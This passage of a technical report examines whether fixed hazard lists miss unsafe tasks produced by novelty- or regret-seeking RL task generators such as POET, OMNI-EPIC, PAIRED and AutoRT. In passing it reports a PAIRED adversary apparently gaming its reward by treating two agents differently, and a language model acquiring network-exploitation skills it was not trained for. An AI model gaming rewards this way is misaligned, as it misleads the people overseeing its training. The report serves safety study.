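# Why novelty-seeking task generators produce hazards that fixed lists miss

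## Task generators, hazard lists and the claim to be tested

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a reward function scores the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high scores more frequent. The environment and the scoring rule together make up a task. For most of the field's history, people wrote the tasks, but a growing number of training systems now use a task generator to produce them automatically. Many generators favour tasks that differ from earlier ones or that the agent cannot quite do yet. An obvious safeguard against hazardous tasks is to list the dangerous kinds before training starts and block any task that matches. This report tests the claim that such a list covers a shrinking share of the hazardous tasks as training continues.

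### Why training systems generate their own tasks

In curriculum learning, an agent starts on relatively simple tasks related to the target task, which shortens the time it needs to learn the target task (*Autonomous Curriculum Design via Relative Entropy Based Task Modifications*, 2025). The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) found that existing methods either assumed a hand-made pool of tasks or generated tasks from rules that people usually tuned by hand. It named fully automated task creation as an open problem.

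One reason to automate task design is that designers cannot foresee every useful case. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) described a robot picking objects out of a warehouse bin. The objects can lie in many arrangements, some stacked on others, and the designer may not know which are typical. Listing all the relevant edge cases "could be impractical or impossible", they wrote, and even a designer who knew them all would need a long time to specify them. This argument applies only partly to hazard lists, which are also written in advance, because a hazard entry can name a whole class ("anything sharp"), while a training task has to be concrete.

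The other reason is that hand-written curricula run out of useful tasks. An agent learns little from a task it always solves or one it never solves. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), which builds practice environments for agents that work at a command line, argues that a task's training value depends on its difficulty relative to the current learner. A fixed pool therefore loses value as the learner improves. According to *SPADE* (2026), hand-curation cannot reach the scale that agents built on language models now require. The same paper trains its environment designer alongside the learner and has it write whole environments as executable Python. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys similar work in web search, tool use, computer use and software engineering. Some of these generators turn the learner's failed attempts into new tasks, and others explore unfamiliar software and make tasks from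 the operations it supports.

Generated tasks can also be better than those people design. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) reports that a generated parkour curriculum outperformed human-designed obstacle courses once transferred to a real robot.

### A robot with three starting tasks

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, built a system that makes a convenient running example, since its robot is about as simple as robots get. It is a simulated R2D2 that can go forward, go backward, turn either way, jump or do nothing. The learner is the robot's control policy, the rule that picks one of these six actions on the basis of camera images and joint readings. (Strictly, OMNI-EPIC trains one specialist policy for each task, and a new specialist starts from a policy that already solved a similar task.)

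The run begins with three human-written tasks: crossing a bridge with two-metre gaps, climbing ten stairs and kicking a ball between two goalposts. These go into an archive of earlier tasks. In each cycle, a large language model receives a few similar entries from the archive and describes a new task that should be learnable and interesting. Another language-model call turns the description into code for the world, the reward function and the conditions that end an attempt. A further check compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds too little. The robot then trains on the remaining tasks. Those it solves enter the archive as solved, and those it still can't solve after several modifications enter as failures.

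In one run, the robot learned to cross the gapped bridge and a bridge with moving segments, and the generator then produced a bridge with both gaps and moving segments. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the generator left boxes out of later platform tasks.

A generator's task space is the set of all tasks it can express, and these spaces vary widely. Dennis and colleagues let the generator set a few free parameters, such as the positions of the obstacles and goal in a maze, so a patient designer could describe the whole space. OMNI-EPIC's space contains every task that Python code can build inside one physics simulator, which is too many for anyone to survey.

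### What a hazard list is and how developers apply one

A hazard list is a fixed enumeration, written before training, of the tasks or skills that count as unsafe. For the R2D2 robot a short one might read:

1. Tasks that reward contact with a person or an animal.
2. Tasks in which the robot touches a sharp object.
3. Tasks in which the robot touches electrical equipment.
4. Tasks that reward a jump or fall from more than one metre.

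Before training begins, the system compares each proposed task with the entries on the hazard list and rejects any match or flags it for human review. The three starting tasks pass. Kicking the ball at a running dog is harder to classify because the ball touches the dog but the robot does not, so the outcome depends on how broadly the checker interprets the first entry.

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) applied a list of this kind to real robots. Over seven months, a fleet of mobile robot arms drove around four office buildings while a language model proposed tasks involving whatever was in view of their cameras. Three safety rules barred tasks involving living things, sharp objects and electrical objects. Other rules stated general principles, such as not injuring people, and the robots' physical limits. A second language-model call returned either a way to carry out each proposal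 or a rejection that named the rule. For example, it rejected a proposal to cut paper with scissors under the rule on sharp objects.

Ahn and colleagues tested the filter by labelling 259 proposals from 64 scenes, and found 31 that it should have rejected. It caught 17 of them (55%) and also rejected 28 acceptable proposals. All 14 misses came from the mode in which a human operator steers the robot, where the prompt specified complex, creative tasks and excluded boring ones. Ahn and colleagues attribute the misses to this push for diversity; the operators refused the tasks when they received them. This result can't establish the whole claim, because the sample is tiny and the 31 include tasks that were merely infeasible. Also, a checker that misses a listed hazard has failed at matching, which is a different fault from a gap in the list.

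The same work also shows that lists can help. Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes with lifelike toy animals, sharp items and people, and prompted the generator to propose unsafe tasks. A filter that had the rules rejected 34 of 36 unsuitable proposals, compared with 4 of 36 for a filter without them. The scenes contained the kinds of things the rules name, so the test measures how well a list handles hazards its writers anticipated.

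Developers like lists because they are easy to write and run. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, point out that users and other stakeholders can also inspect written rules, change them and draft them collectively. The idea is old for this field. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, proposed a benchmark in which a search algorithm receives a list of undesirable kinds of solution and must find good solutions of other kinds without ever discovering high-scoring ones of the listed kinds. Lists are still used in *SkillHarness* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer. There, the model that proposes practice goals receives a written safety policy and a summary of the skills learned so far.

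Sermanet and colleagues, two of whom had worked on AutoRT, judged its hand-written rules limited in rare unsafe situations and called everyday safety constraints "hard to exhaustively enumerate". For example, a soft toy must not go on a hot stove. If the stove burns gas, nothing in the scene is living, sharp or electrical, so only AutoRT's catch-all rule against injuring people could stop the task, and only if the checker infers the risk of fire. In another of their examples, gripping a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table may be fine for a demolition robot but is not fine for a robot butler clearing the dishes. A list entry on chainsaws has to describe the setting to get both cases right.

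### Hazardous tasks and unsafe skills

A simulated task can be hazardous because of what it teaches the learner, even though no one gets hurt in the simulator. An unsafe skill is an ability acquired in training that could cause unacceptable harm if used. The simplest kind of hazardous task explicitly rewards such a skill. *FATE* (2026), which describes a generator of robot tasks, warns that such methods may make harmful automation easier to develop and that feasibility in simulation does not guarantee safety in the real world.

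The trouble is that harmless-looking tasks can teach unsafe skills too. One of the environments that Faldor and colleagues print in full puts a door in the robot's way and a lever two metres in front of it; touching the lever opens the door, and the robot succeeds by getting through. Nothing on the sample list objects. Yet a robot that has learned to look for the mechanism that opens a closed door has learned something that matters if a closed door is what keeps it out of a room with children in it. (The R2D2 policy would hardly transfer to a real building. A more general learner's might.)

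A real instance comes from a much larger system, Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and restricted access to because it could find and exploit security flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks, and the skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The British government's AI Security Institute confirmed in controlled tests that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. The tests did not establish how the model acquired this skill, so the only evidence for that is Anthropic's account. If that account is right, a list that blocked every task about hacking would not have blocked the training that produced these skills,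 whether people or a generator wrote the training tasks.

### Two ways to measure coverage

Coverage is the share of the hazardous tasks generated that match an entry on the list. Let $H_t$ be the set of hazardous tasks in batch $t$ of a run, and $M_t$ the part of $H_t$ that matches some entry. Current coverage looks at the latest batch alone, and cumulative coverage counts everything so far:

$$c_t = \frac{|M_t|}{|H_t|}, \qquad C_T = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} |M_t|}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} |H_t|}$$

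Current and cumulative coverage can differ widely. Suppose that each of five batches contains 20 hazardous tasks and that the list matches 18, 16, 12, 8 and 4 of them. Current coverage falls from 90% to 20%, while cumulative coverage is 58% after the fifth batch. A developer who tracked only cumulative coverage would believe that the list caught most hazards when it was missing four out of five new ones.

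Both numbers are hard to obtain because someone has to identify the hazardous tasks in the denominator without relying on the list. Ahn and colleagues did something close to this when they labelled their 259 proposals, but they counted unsafe and infeasible tasks together. Both measures also give a bruised shin the same weight as a house fire and omit unsafe skills that the learner picked up from harmless tasks, so a list with perfect coverage could still have prevented very little harm.

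### The four premises

The claim of shrinking coverage rests on four premises, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. *The generator's reward falls for familiar tasks.* "Reward" has to include any score, prompt or filter that decides which tasks survive, since OMNI-EPIC's generator works from a prompt and an interestingness check. The evidence is the published algorithms themselves. In the system of Dennis and colleagues, for example, a task scores nothing once the learner does as well on it as a second agent trained for comparison. This makes mastered tasks unrewarding, which is not quite the same as rewarding tasks for being unlike the archive.

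2. *The generator's output therefore changes.* Only experiments that compare early tasks with late ones can settle this, because the "therefore" can fail. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes a collapse of diversity in language models that set their own tasks in fields with no automatic check on the answers: the model drifts back to clean, familiar tasks that resemble its original training data. A reward for novelty pushes the other way, but nothing guarantees that it wins.

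3. *Hazards exist outside the list.* The relevant evidence is observational, namely reported cases of tasks or behaviour that nobody foresaw and the record of other fields that have relied on lists. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended AI agents, argue that continual novelty makes failures hard to enumerate in advance, while granting that written rules still prevent some classes of failure. This is reasoning about such systems, with no measurement behind it. The premise also needs a supplement before coverage can be said to *shrink*: the generator must move towards unlisted hazards faster than towards listed ones. A generator that wandered from bridges to mazes would satisfy the second premise and might produce no new hazard at all.

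4. *The list does not change.* Here the evidence concerns what developers do, since any of them can make the premise false by editing the file. Sheth and colleagues hold that a safety judgement made at one point in a run may not apply to later and stranger outputs, which is an argument for such editing. How much it would help depends on how quickly people notice an unlisted hazard and on how many tasks the generator has produced by then.

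## Generators rewarded for producing unfamiliar tasks

The premise that a generator earns less reward for familiar tasks is the easiest of the four to check. If it holds for a given system, the published code or prompts must contain a step that penalizes or rejects tasks for being too similar to earlier ones. Five related methods contain such a step, though its form differs considerably among them, and the oldest, novelty search, does not generate tasks.

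### Novelty search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. "Better" normally means closer to a goal. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) describes novelty search as the same procedure with a measure of novelty in place of the measure of success.

The usual example is a simulated robot in a maze. A goal-based search scores each robot by the straight-line distance from its final position to the exit. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) notes that dead ends make this score deceptive, because a robot can stop next to the exit but behind a wall. Novelty search ignores the exit and favours robots that stop where no other robot has stopped.

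*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) defines the novelty score as a mean distance to the nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}\big(b(x),\,b(v_i)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the candidate and $b(x)$ describes its behaviour (for the maze robot, the coordinates of its final position). The $v_i$ are the $k$ candidates, drawn from both the archive and the current population, whose behaviour is closest to that of $x$.

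If $k=2$ and earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (9, 0), a robot A that stops at (2, 0) is 1 and 2 units from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 1.5. Robot B stops at (3, 4), which is 4 units from (3, 0) and 5 from (0, 0), so it scores 4.5 and is favoured for copying. If B's position then enters the archive, a third robot that stops at the same spot has its nearest neighbours 0 and 4 units away and scores only 2. If that position joins the archive too, the next robot to stop there scores 0.

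Without the archive, a population of robots could leave a corner of the maze and later earn high scores for going back. Some implementations add the most novel candidates to the archive, and others add a random sample. Most set $k$ to 15, as the original work did. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* tested this value again on new mazes and found it best for the medium and hard ones.

A person still has to decide what $b(x)$ records, and *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls this the most challenging aspect of the method. If $b(x)$ records only where a robot stops, two robots that stop in the same place count as identical, even if one hit every wall on the way and the other hit none. The score does not reflect the robot's route or anything else that $b(x)$ omits.

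Novelty search originally selected behaviours in a maze that stayed the same, so a hazard list would have had only one task to check. Later systems borrowed its novelty score, which works on anything for which someone can define a distance. *SAFE*, for example, evolves objective functions along with solutions and applies a novelty score to the functions, which are the scoring half of a task.

### POET

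A large task space contains endless new tasks that lead to nothing useful, and *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones* reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. Task generators therefore tend to combine novelty with a test of whether a task is worth training on. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, did this for obstacle courses in a two-dimensional world. The learner is a simulated two-legged walker, and a few parameters describe each course: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps, and ground roughness. A run begins with a flat course and an untrained controller. POET has one controller for each course and keeps training it there.

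At regular intervals POET makes new courses:

1. It picks out the courses whose own controller scores at least 200, which roughly means that the walker can reach the end. Only these may become parents.
2. It copies randomly chosen parents and changes some of their parameters by one step each, until it has up to 512 children. A gap, for instance, grows or shrinks by 0.4 and can never exceed 10. Each child starts with a copy of its parent's controller.
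3. It applies the minimal criterion. The copied controller must score between 50 and 300 on the child, and POET throws out every course that falls outside this range as too hard or too easy.
4. It ranks the remaining children by novelty, the mean distance between a child's parameters and those of its five nearest neighbours.
5. It works down the ranking. For each child it tries the controllers from all the other courses, keeps whichever does best and applies the minimal criterion again, because a course that was hard for one controller may be trivial for another. It stops when it has admitted its quota.
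6. If the number of active courses now exceeds the limit (20 in the main experiments), it retires the oldest to an archive.

Retired courses still count as neighbours in the fourth step, so the generator gains nothing by recreating them. Adding a new kind of obstacle also earns more reward than only enlarging an old one. Suppose a parent course has gaps but no stumps. A child whose widest gaps grow by 0.4 lies 0.4 away from the parent. If the child also gains stumps up to 0.4 high, the distance is about 0.57, because the two changes combine like the two shorter sides of a right triangle.

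The upper limit of 300 excludes courses that are familiar in another sense, because the walkers already handle them almost perfectly, even if no earlier course had the same parameters.

Wang and colleagues describe the ranking in two conflicting ways. In their account of the walking experiment, when too many courses pass the minimal criterion, those with the lowest scores enter first. The algorithm in the supplement, the overview of the method and the follow-up paper all rank courses by novelty, so Wang and colleagues probably intended that. If the experiment did admit the lowest-scoring courses first, it selected for difficulty, and the first premise would hold for POET mainly because the walkers keep improving.

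Even on the favourable reading, POET is a weak example of a fixed list covering less over time. It builds every course from the same few parameters, each with a maximum. A safety engineer worried about long falls could write "no gap wider than 3" on the first day, and that entry would still cover every wide gap on the last day. The novelty score pushes the generator to vary the same parameters the engineer would use to write the list.

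### Enhanced POET

In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) saw those fixed dimensions as a defect. In the original system, the same hand-coded parameters both build a course and measure how far it lies from others, so the generator can only look for differences that a designer has thought of. The new version counts a course as new if it changes which of the walkers' controllers do well and which do badly.

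POET first evaluates every controller, active or archived, on the course and stores the scores. It then clips the scores, setting any that fall below a lower bound or above an upper bound to that bound. Finally, it replaces the scores with ranks and rescales these to run from −0.5 to 0.5. The resulting list of numbers represents the course, and POET uses its distances from other courses' lists in the same nearest-neighbour formula as before, again with five neighbours.

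An invented example with three controllers and bounds of 50 and 300 shows the effect:

| Course | Scores of A, B, C | After clipping | Rescaled ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 320, 250, 180 | 300, 250, 180 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Small gaps | 260, 200, 90 | 260, 200, 90 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| High stumps | 20, 150, 240 | 50, 150, 240 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The course with small gaps is harder for every controller but preserves their ranking, so its distance from flat ground is zero. The course with high stumps reverses the ranking, so its distance from flat ground is about 1.41. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a walker that holds one leg up. It wastes energy on flat ground and ranks last there, but the raised leg clears stumps that trip the others. Clipping matters where several controllers fail outright, because it ties their very low scores and so keeps the differences between them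 from making a course look new.

Because the measure no longer refers to stumps or gaps, the designers could let the generator draw courses much more freely. A small neural network takes each horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Evolution adds nodes and connections to the network, so the landscape can gain detail without a fixed limit. Two such networks may have different numbers of parts, so there is no obvious way to compare them parameter by parameter, but the measure can still rank the same walkers on any two landscapes. The new measure is more general, but on the original courses it needed about 82% more computation than the hand-coded one to reach the same variety.

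After this change, the generator is no longer rewarded for the features a hazard list describes, such as wider gaps, in themselves. It will produce any shape of ground that changes how the walkers rank, and nobody can predict which shapes will do that. But they are all shapes of ground, so even an infinite task space can contain only a few kinds of hazard. A list entry that forbids any drop of more than a metre applies to a landscape from a neural network as easily as to one from five parameters, provided that the checker measures the drop instead of looking for an obstacle labelled "gap".

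### OMNI

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) replaced formulas for novelty with a model of interestingness, a language model that has learned from human writing what people find worth doing. They pointed out that a robot could spend forever learning to arrange silverware in slightly different positions, and each arrangement would be both new and learnable. Past attempts to define interesting differences had produced systems that satisfied the definition without serving its purpose.

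OMNI first works out which tasks the learner is currently getting better at. It tests the learner on every task at intervals and corrects the success rate for what random actions would achieve. It then keeps two running averages of the result, a quick one ($p_{\text{recent}}$) and a slow one ($p_{\text{gradual}}$). Learning progress is the gap between them after a reweighting:

$$LP=\big|f(p_{\text{recent}})-f(p_{\text{gradual}})\big|,\qquad f(p)=\frac{0.9\,p}{p+0.1\,(1-2p)}$$

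The function $f$ magnifies changes at low success rates. Learning progress is about 0.19 when the quick average is 20% and the slow one is 10%, but only about 0.015 when they are 90% and 80%. Once the learner has mastered a task, the two averages converge and learning progress falls to zero. But the formula uses the absolute difference between the averages, so a task regains weight when the learner starts to forget it. OMNI will therefore bring back old tasks, which none of the novelty scores above would do.

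The model of interestingness then divides the tasks into interesting and boring. OMNI labels the task with the highest success rate interesting and prompts the language model to identify which remaining tasks are boring for a learner that can already do it. OMNI repeats this with the unlabelled task that has the next highest success rate until every task has a label. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, "collect wood" might come first. The language model marks "collect 2 wood" up to "collect 10 wood" as boring, and the next interesting task might be "place table".

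OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001. If "collect 2 wood" is boring, "place table" is not, and both show equal learning progress, the learner will practise "place table" about a thousand times as often. This is the harshest penalty for resemblance so far, but it doesn't exclude boring tasks entirely.

In these experiments, the generator only chooses tasks from a fixed pool. The pool has 1,128 tasks for Crafter and 1,364 for BabyAI, a second grid world. A careful person could read through either pool in a day or two and add any missing hazards to the list.

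Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without a fixed pool, in a simulated kitchen. GPT-4 received a list of tasks the learner did well (a success rate above 60%) and a list of those it had tried but could not yet do, and proposed three more. The researchers prompted it for tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, and defined interesting tasks as sufficiently different from what the learner could do, novel, diverse and at least worth learning. They also told it not to repeat any task on either list. GPT-4 wrote each task in words and again as a sequence of object states for the simulator to check, such as "the apple is in hand" followed by "the apple is not in hand". The kitchen has only 43 kinds of object, but a sequence can be any length, so the number of possible tasks is unlimited.

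### Tasks written as code

OMNI-EPIC, the system that trains the R2D2 robot, keeps the model of interestingness and removes most of the remaining limits on what a task can be. For each new proposal, it selects a random task from the archive and uses the archived tasks most similar to it as examples. Faldor and colleagues chose similar examples over contrasting ones so that each new task could build on earlier ones.

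The proposal has to differ from the examples it came with, but a language model that has seen only a small part of the archive may reinvent something from another part. This is one reason for the second interestingness check, in which the system looks up the neighbours of the *new* task and asks a language model whether it is, for instance, novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile beside them. (The other reason is that language models often judge a finished idea better than they produce one.)

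After training, separate generated code checks whether the robot has succeeded. If the robot has failed, the environment generator may simplify the world or change the reward before the next attempt. Later comparisons include archived failures as well as successes, so even a task the robot never learned counts as familiar.

This is structurally close to novelty search. The system finds the nearest neighbours in an archive, but it uses a language model's assessment instead of the mean distance to them.

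In describing their system OMNI-EPIC, Faldor and colleagues use the term "Darwin completeness", from earlier work by their co-author Jeff Clune, for a generator's ability to produce any possible learning environment. Python can express any computation, so a generator free to write arbitrary Python could in principle build anything a computer can simulate. They mention logic problems and the construction of a working computer inside Minecraft. OMNI-EPIC is not Darwin complete because all its tasks run in one physics simulator, PyBullet. Faldor and colleagues suggest removing this restriction by letting the system download and modify other simulators or write its own.

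The generator also writes the reward function, so hazards are harder to list. Faldor and colleagues describe a robot, a ball and a moving target. In the same simulated world, one reward function gives the robot a positive reward when the ball hits the target, and another penalises any contact with the target. If the target stands for a pedestrian, the first task is hazardous and the second is useful safety training. A checker that inspects only the objects in the scene would treat the two tasks alike.

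A checker also cannot assume that a task's description matches its code. In the kitchen version of OMNI, GPT-4 proposed "Slice the potato with the knife", but the code that decides success only requires the learner to see the potato, see the knife and end up with a sliced potato. In a comparison run with random tasks, the code required a knife in a pot, but GPT-4's English version put a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave. A checker reading the English would have flagged the knife in the microwave, a hazard that the code did not reward.

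### What counts as unfamiliar

| Method | What it compares | With what | What happens to a near-repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Behaviour, such as final position | Nearest neighbours in archive and population | Low score |
| POET | Parameters of the course | Five nearest active or retired courses | Low place in the queue |
| Enhanced POET | Order in which the course ranks all controllers | Five nearest active or archived courses | Low place in the queue |
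| OMNI | Task descriptions, as a language model judges them | Tasks already classed as interesting | Sampling weight cut to a thousandth |
| OMNI-EPIC | Descriptions and code, as a language model judges them | Most similar archived tasks | Discarded |

These measures can give different results for the same task. Suppose the R2D2 robot has learned to push a box onto a target, and a new task puts the target in front of the only door of an occupied room. The new task involves nothing on the sample hazard list from the introduction, since the robot does not fall or touch a person, blade or wire. The task is almost a repeat when measured by distance between parameters, because only the target's coordinates have changed. It is also a repeat when measured by controller rankings, since whichever robot pushed the box best before will presumably do so again. But a language model may well detect that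 the robot is now shutting someone in and count that as a real difference. Such a model can distinguish tasks by what they mean, and many hazards depend on what an action means in its setting. A generator that uses one can therefore earn reward for a kind of difference that POET could not detect.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar contrast. They replaced the language model's judgement with distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar sentences close together. This worked as well as the language model when the boring tasks were simple repeats such as "collect 2 wood", but worse when they included combinations of familiar tasks. The embedding measure tended to overrate "collect wood and stone", a longer sentence, relative to "collect coal", which reads much like "collect wood" but requires a new skill.

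The language model can also wrongly reject new tasks as repeats. When the pool contained synonyms, it dismissed "gather wood" as a repeat of "collect wood". The phrases mean the same thing in English, but the learner encoded each word as an unrelated symbol and had to learn the second task from scratch. The results improved after the researchers explained this in the prompt. A task can evidently be familiar to the language model but new to the learner, and unsafe skills depend on what the learner picks up.

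### Whether human interest steers away from harm

If a language model learned what is interesting from human writing, it may also have learned what is decent, and its choice of tasks might avoid harm without any list. This objection has some merit. "Worthwhile" is a value judgement, and some of OMNI-EPIC's tasks read like the work of a well-meaning person. In one, the robot searches a building for a box that represents a person and guides it to the exit. In another, it clears bricks, metal and planks from a construction site while avoiding a moving bulldozer and excavator, a precaution that nobody had told the generator to include.

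In the code for the construction site, the robot loses 1 point for touching a vehicle and earns 100 for finishing the job, and the function that decides success does not check for collisions. A robot that repeatedly bumped into the excavator but still sorted the debris would enter the archive as a success, and its policy could become the starting point for later tasks.

More generally, nothing in the published criteria scores safety. Zhang and colleagues print the prompts for all three of their test worlds, and these ask for difference, novelty, diversity and learning value. Faldor and colleagues describe their second check in much the same terms. The examples that Zhang and colleagues wrote to show GPT-3 what interesting means include making a stone sword, which is harmless in a mining game but suggests how far the criterion is from any thought of harm. In the kitchen, GPT-4 saw that the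 learner could locate an apple, a knife and a potato, and two of its three proposals were to pick up the knife and to slice the potato with it. Its stated reasoning dealt with which objects the learner could recognise and whether it could handle them yet, and did not mention that one of them was sharp. (The sample hazard list would have flagged both proposals under its entry on sharp objects, so this case counts against relying on the model of interestingness and in favour of the list.)

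AutoRT, the office robot system described earlier, provides the closest thing to a measurement. Its filter was also a language model trained on human text, and without written safety rules it let through nearly all the unsuitable proposals. The comparison is loose because that filter assessed whether and how a robot could do a task, not whether the task was worth learning. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a model to reject hazardous tasks without instructions to do so.

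OMNI and OMNI-EPIC consult the model of interestingness but do not train their generators to maximize its ratings. Zhang and colleagues expect that a generator trained to do so would eventually find tasks that the model rates highly for bad reasons. The same training would put pressure on any ethical standards the model had learned along with its sense of what is interesting. The researchers suggest using human or AI feedback to teach the model to avoid dangerous tasks, which would add a safety criterion that the current prompts lack.

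## Generators rewarded for finding what the learner cannot yet do

PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, and its successor ACCEL reward tasks on which the learner does worse than it could. Neither compares new tasks with old ones, whether through a novelty score or a language model that screens out repeats, so a familiar task loses its reward only if practice has made the learner good at it. The first premise therefore holds for these systems indirectly, and it fails when practice doesn't improve the learner's performance.

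### Underspecified environments and regret

Both systems start from an underspecified environment, a simulated world in which the designer fixes the actions, the observations and the rules of the simulation but leaves a set $\Theta$ of parameters free. Each choice of values $\theta$ from this set gives one complete task, called a level in the papers. For a maze, $\theta$ is the layout. Dennis and colleagues also tested a simulated hopping robot, for which $\theta$ is a sequence of extra torques on the joints at each time step.

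The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level is the return it forgoes there:

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)=U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta)-U_\theta(\pi)$$

$U_\theta$ is the total reward collected on the level, with later rewards discounted, and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best possible policy for that level. Regret is zero when the learner collects as much reward as the best policy would. Nobody knows $\pi^*_\theta$ for any but the simplest tasks, so every practical system must estimate regret, and PAIRED and ACCEL do so differently.

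### PAIRED

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the learner that the developers care about. The antagonist is a second learner, and its score stands in for the best achievable. The adversary is the task generator. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary sets the free parameters. In the mazes it places the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
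2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

An older approach, minimax training, had no antagonist and rewarded the adversary for lowering the learner's score. The easiest way to do that is to wall off the goal, but a learner gains nothing from a maze no one can solve. In PAIRED, the learner and the antagonist both fail such a maze, so their scores are equal and the adversary gets no reward.

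Suppose the antagonist scores 0.9 on task A and the protagonist scores 0.2. Regret is 0.7, so training makes the adversary generate tasks like A more often. The protagonist practises until it scores 0.85, and regret on A falls to 0.05. Task B, which has a regret of 0.4, used to earn the adversary less reward than A but now earns it eight times as much.

This calculation does not depend on how B differs from A. B could be a new kind of maze, or A with the goal moved to a corner that the protagonist fails to search. The generator gets no reward for a task unlike any other in the run if the protagonist does it as well as the antagonist at the first attempt. For example, the earlier task of pushing a box in front of an occupied room's only door has a regret close to zero because the robot already knows how to push a box. The generator would get more reward for a task with an unfamiliar latch,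 provided the antagonist could open it.

*PACE* (2026) gives the usual account, that the generator must construct increasingly complex levels as the protagonist improves. Dennis and colleagues add that the increase should be gradual. If the reward function includes a bonus for speed, the antagonist earns more on easier levels, so regret is highest on the easiest level that the protagonist still fails. They observed mazes with longer paths as training went on. But this account depends on the antagonist continuing to find things the protagonist can't do and the protagonist continuing to catch up, and other researchers have found cases where one of these doesn't happen.

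The antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist, so it tends to lack the same skills. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) tested PAIRED in mazes that could include a key. Neither agent had learned to use one, so mazes that required it produced little regret and the adversary was unlikely to generate them. The trained protagonist then did extremely poorly on hand-designed mazes that needed the key. The same limit would apply to an unsafe skill, because PAIRED can't reward tasks that demand it until the antagonist has learned it elsewhere.

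The antagonist's score can also be misleading. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a PAIRED adversary that appeared to tell the two agents apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap between their scores and increased the adversary's reward without giving the protagonist a harder task to master.

### ACCEL

ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) creates new levels by mutating stored ones, without an antagonist or a trained adversary. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built it on Prioritized Level Replay, an earlier method that generates random levels, stores those with high estimated regret in a buffer and trains the learner on them. After the learner trains on a stored level, ACCEL also makes a few random edits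 to it, such as adding or removing a block in a maze or moving the goal. The learner then attempts the edited level without training on it, and ACCEL adds that level to the buffer only if its estimated regret is high enough. The maze experiments started with empty rooms.

The estimate is the positive value loss:

$$\text{PVL}=\frac{A_0^{+}+A_1^{+}+\dots+A_T^{+}}{T},\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

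During training, the learner also predicts how much reward it will collect from each step onwards. The error $\delta_t$ is how much better step $t$ turns out than predicted. $A_t$ adds up the errors from step $t$ to the end of the attempt, with the constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ reducing the weight of later ones, and the plus sign turns a negative total into zero. $T$ is the length of the attempt. Ignoring the constants, if a learner predicts 0.3 and then reaches a goal worth 1, its errors add up to 0.7. If it predicts 0.8 and fails, the sum is negative and counts as zero. The reasoning is that a learner that sometimes exceeds its prediction could probably do so more often. Once its predictions have settled, a learner does not exceed them on a level where it has never succeeded, so ACCEL gives that level a low score too, whether or not another learner could solve it.

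ACCEL also assumes that regret varies smoothly with the parameters, so that a small edit to a high-regret level usually gives another high-regret level. If it did not, editing would be no better than generating levels at random. But levels with similar regret can require different behaviour. Parker-Holder and colleagues show three edited descendants of one maze that look alike from the starting point but require the learner to go in different directions. Two levels could likewise have nearly the same regret while only one teaches something dangerous.

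ACCEL's buffer resembles the archives of novelty search and POET, but those archives lower the score of anything close to their contents, while ACCEL makes close copies of the levels in its buffer. It therefore normally produces near-repeats of stored levels, and each one survives for as long as the learner does badly on it. Parker-Holder and colleagues stress that their levels became complex without a novelty bonus. They also say that they did nothing to encourage diversity and that larger design spaces would probably need such encouragement.

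### Regret that practice cannot remove

A generator that maximizes regret is rewarded for continuing to produce levels where regret stays high no matter how long the learner trains. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls this regret stagnation.

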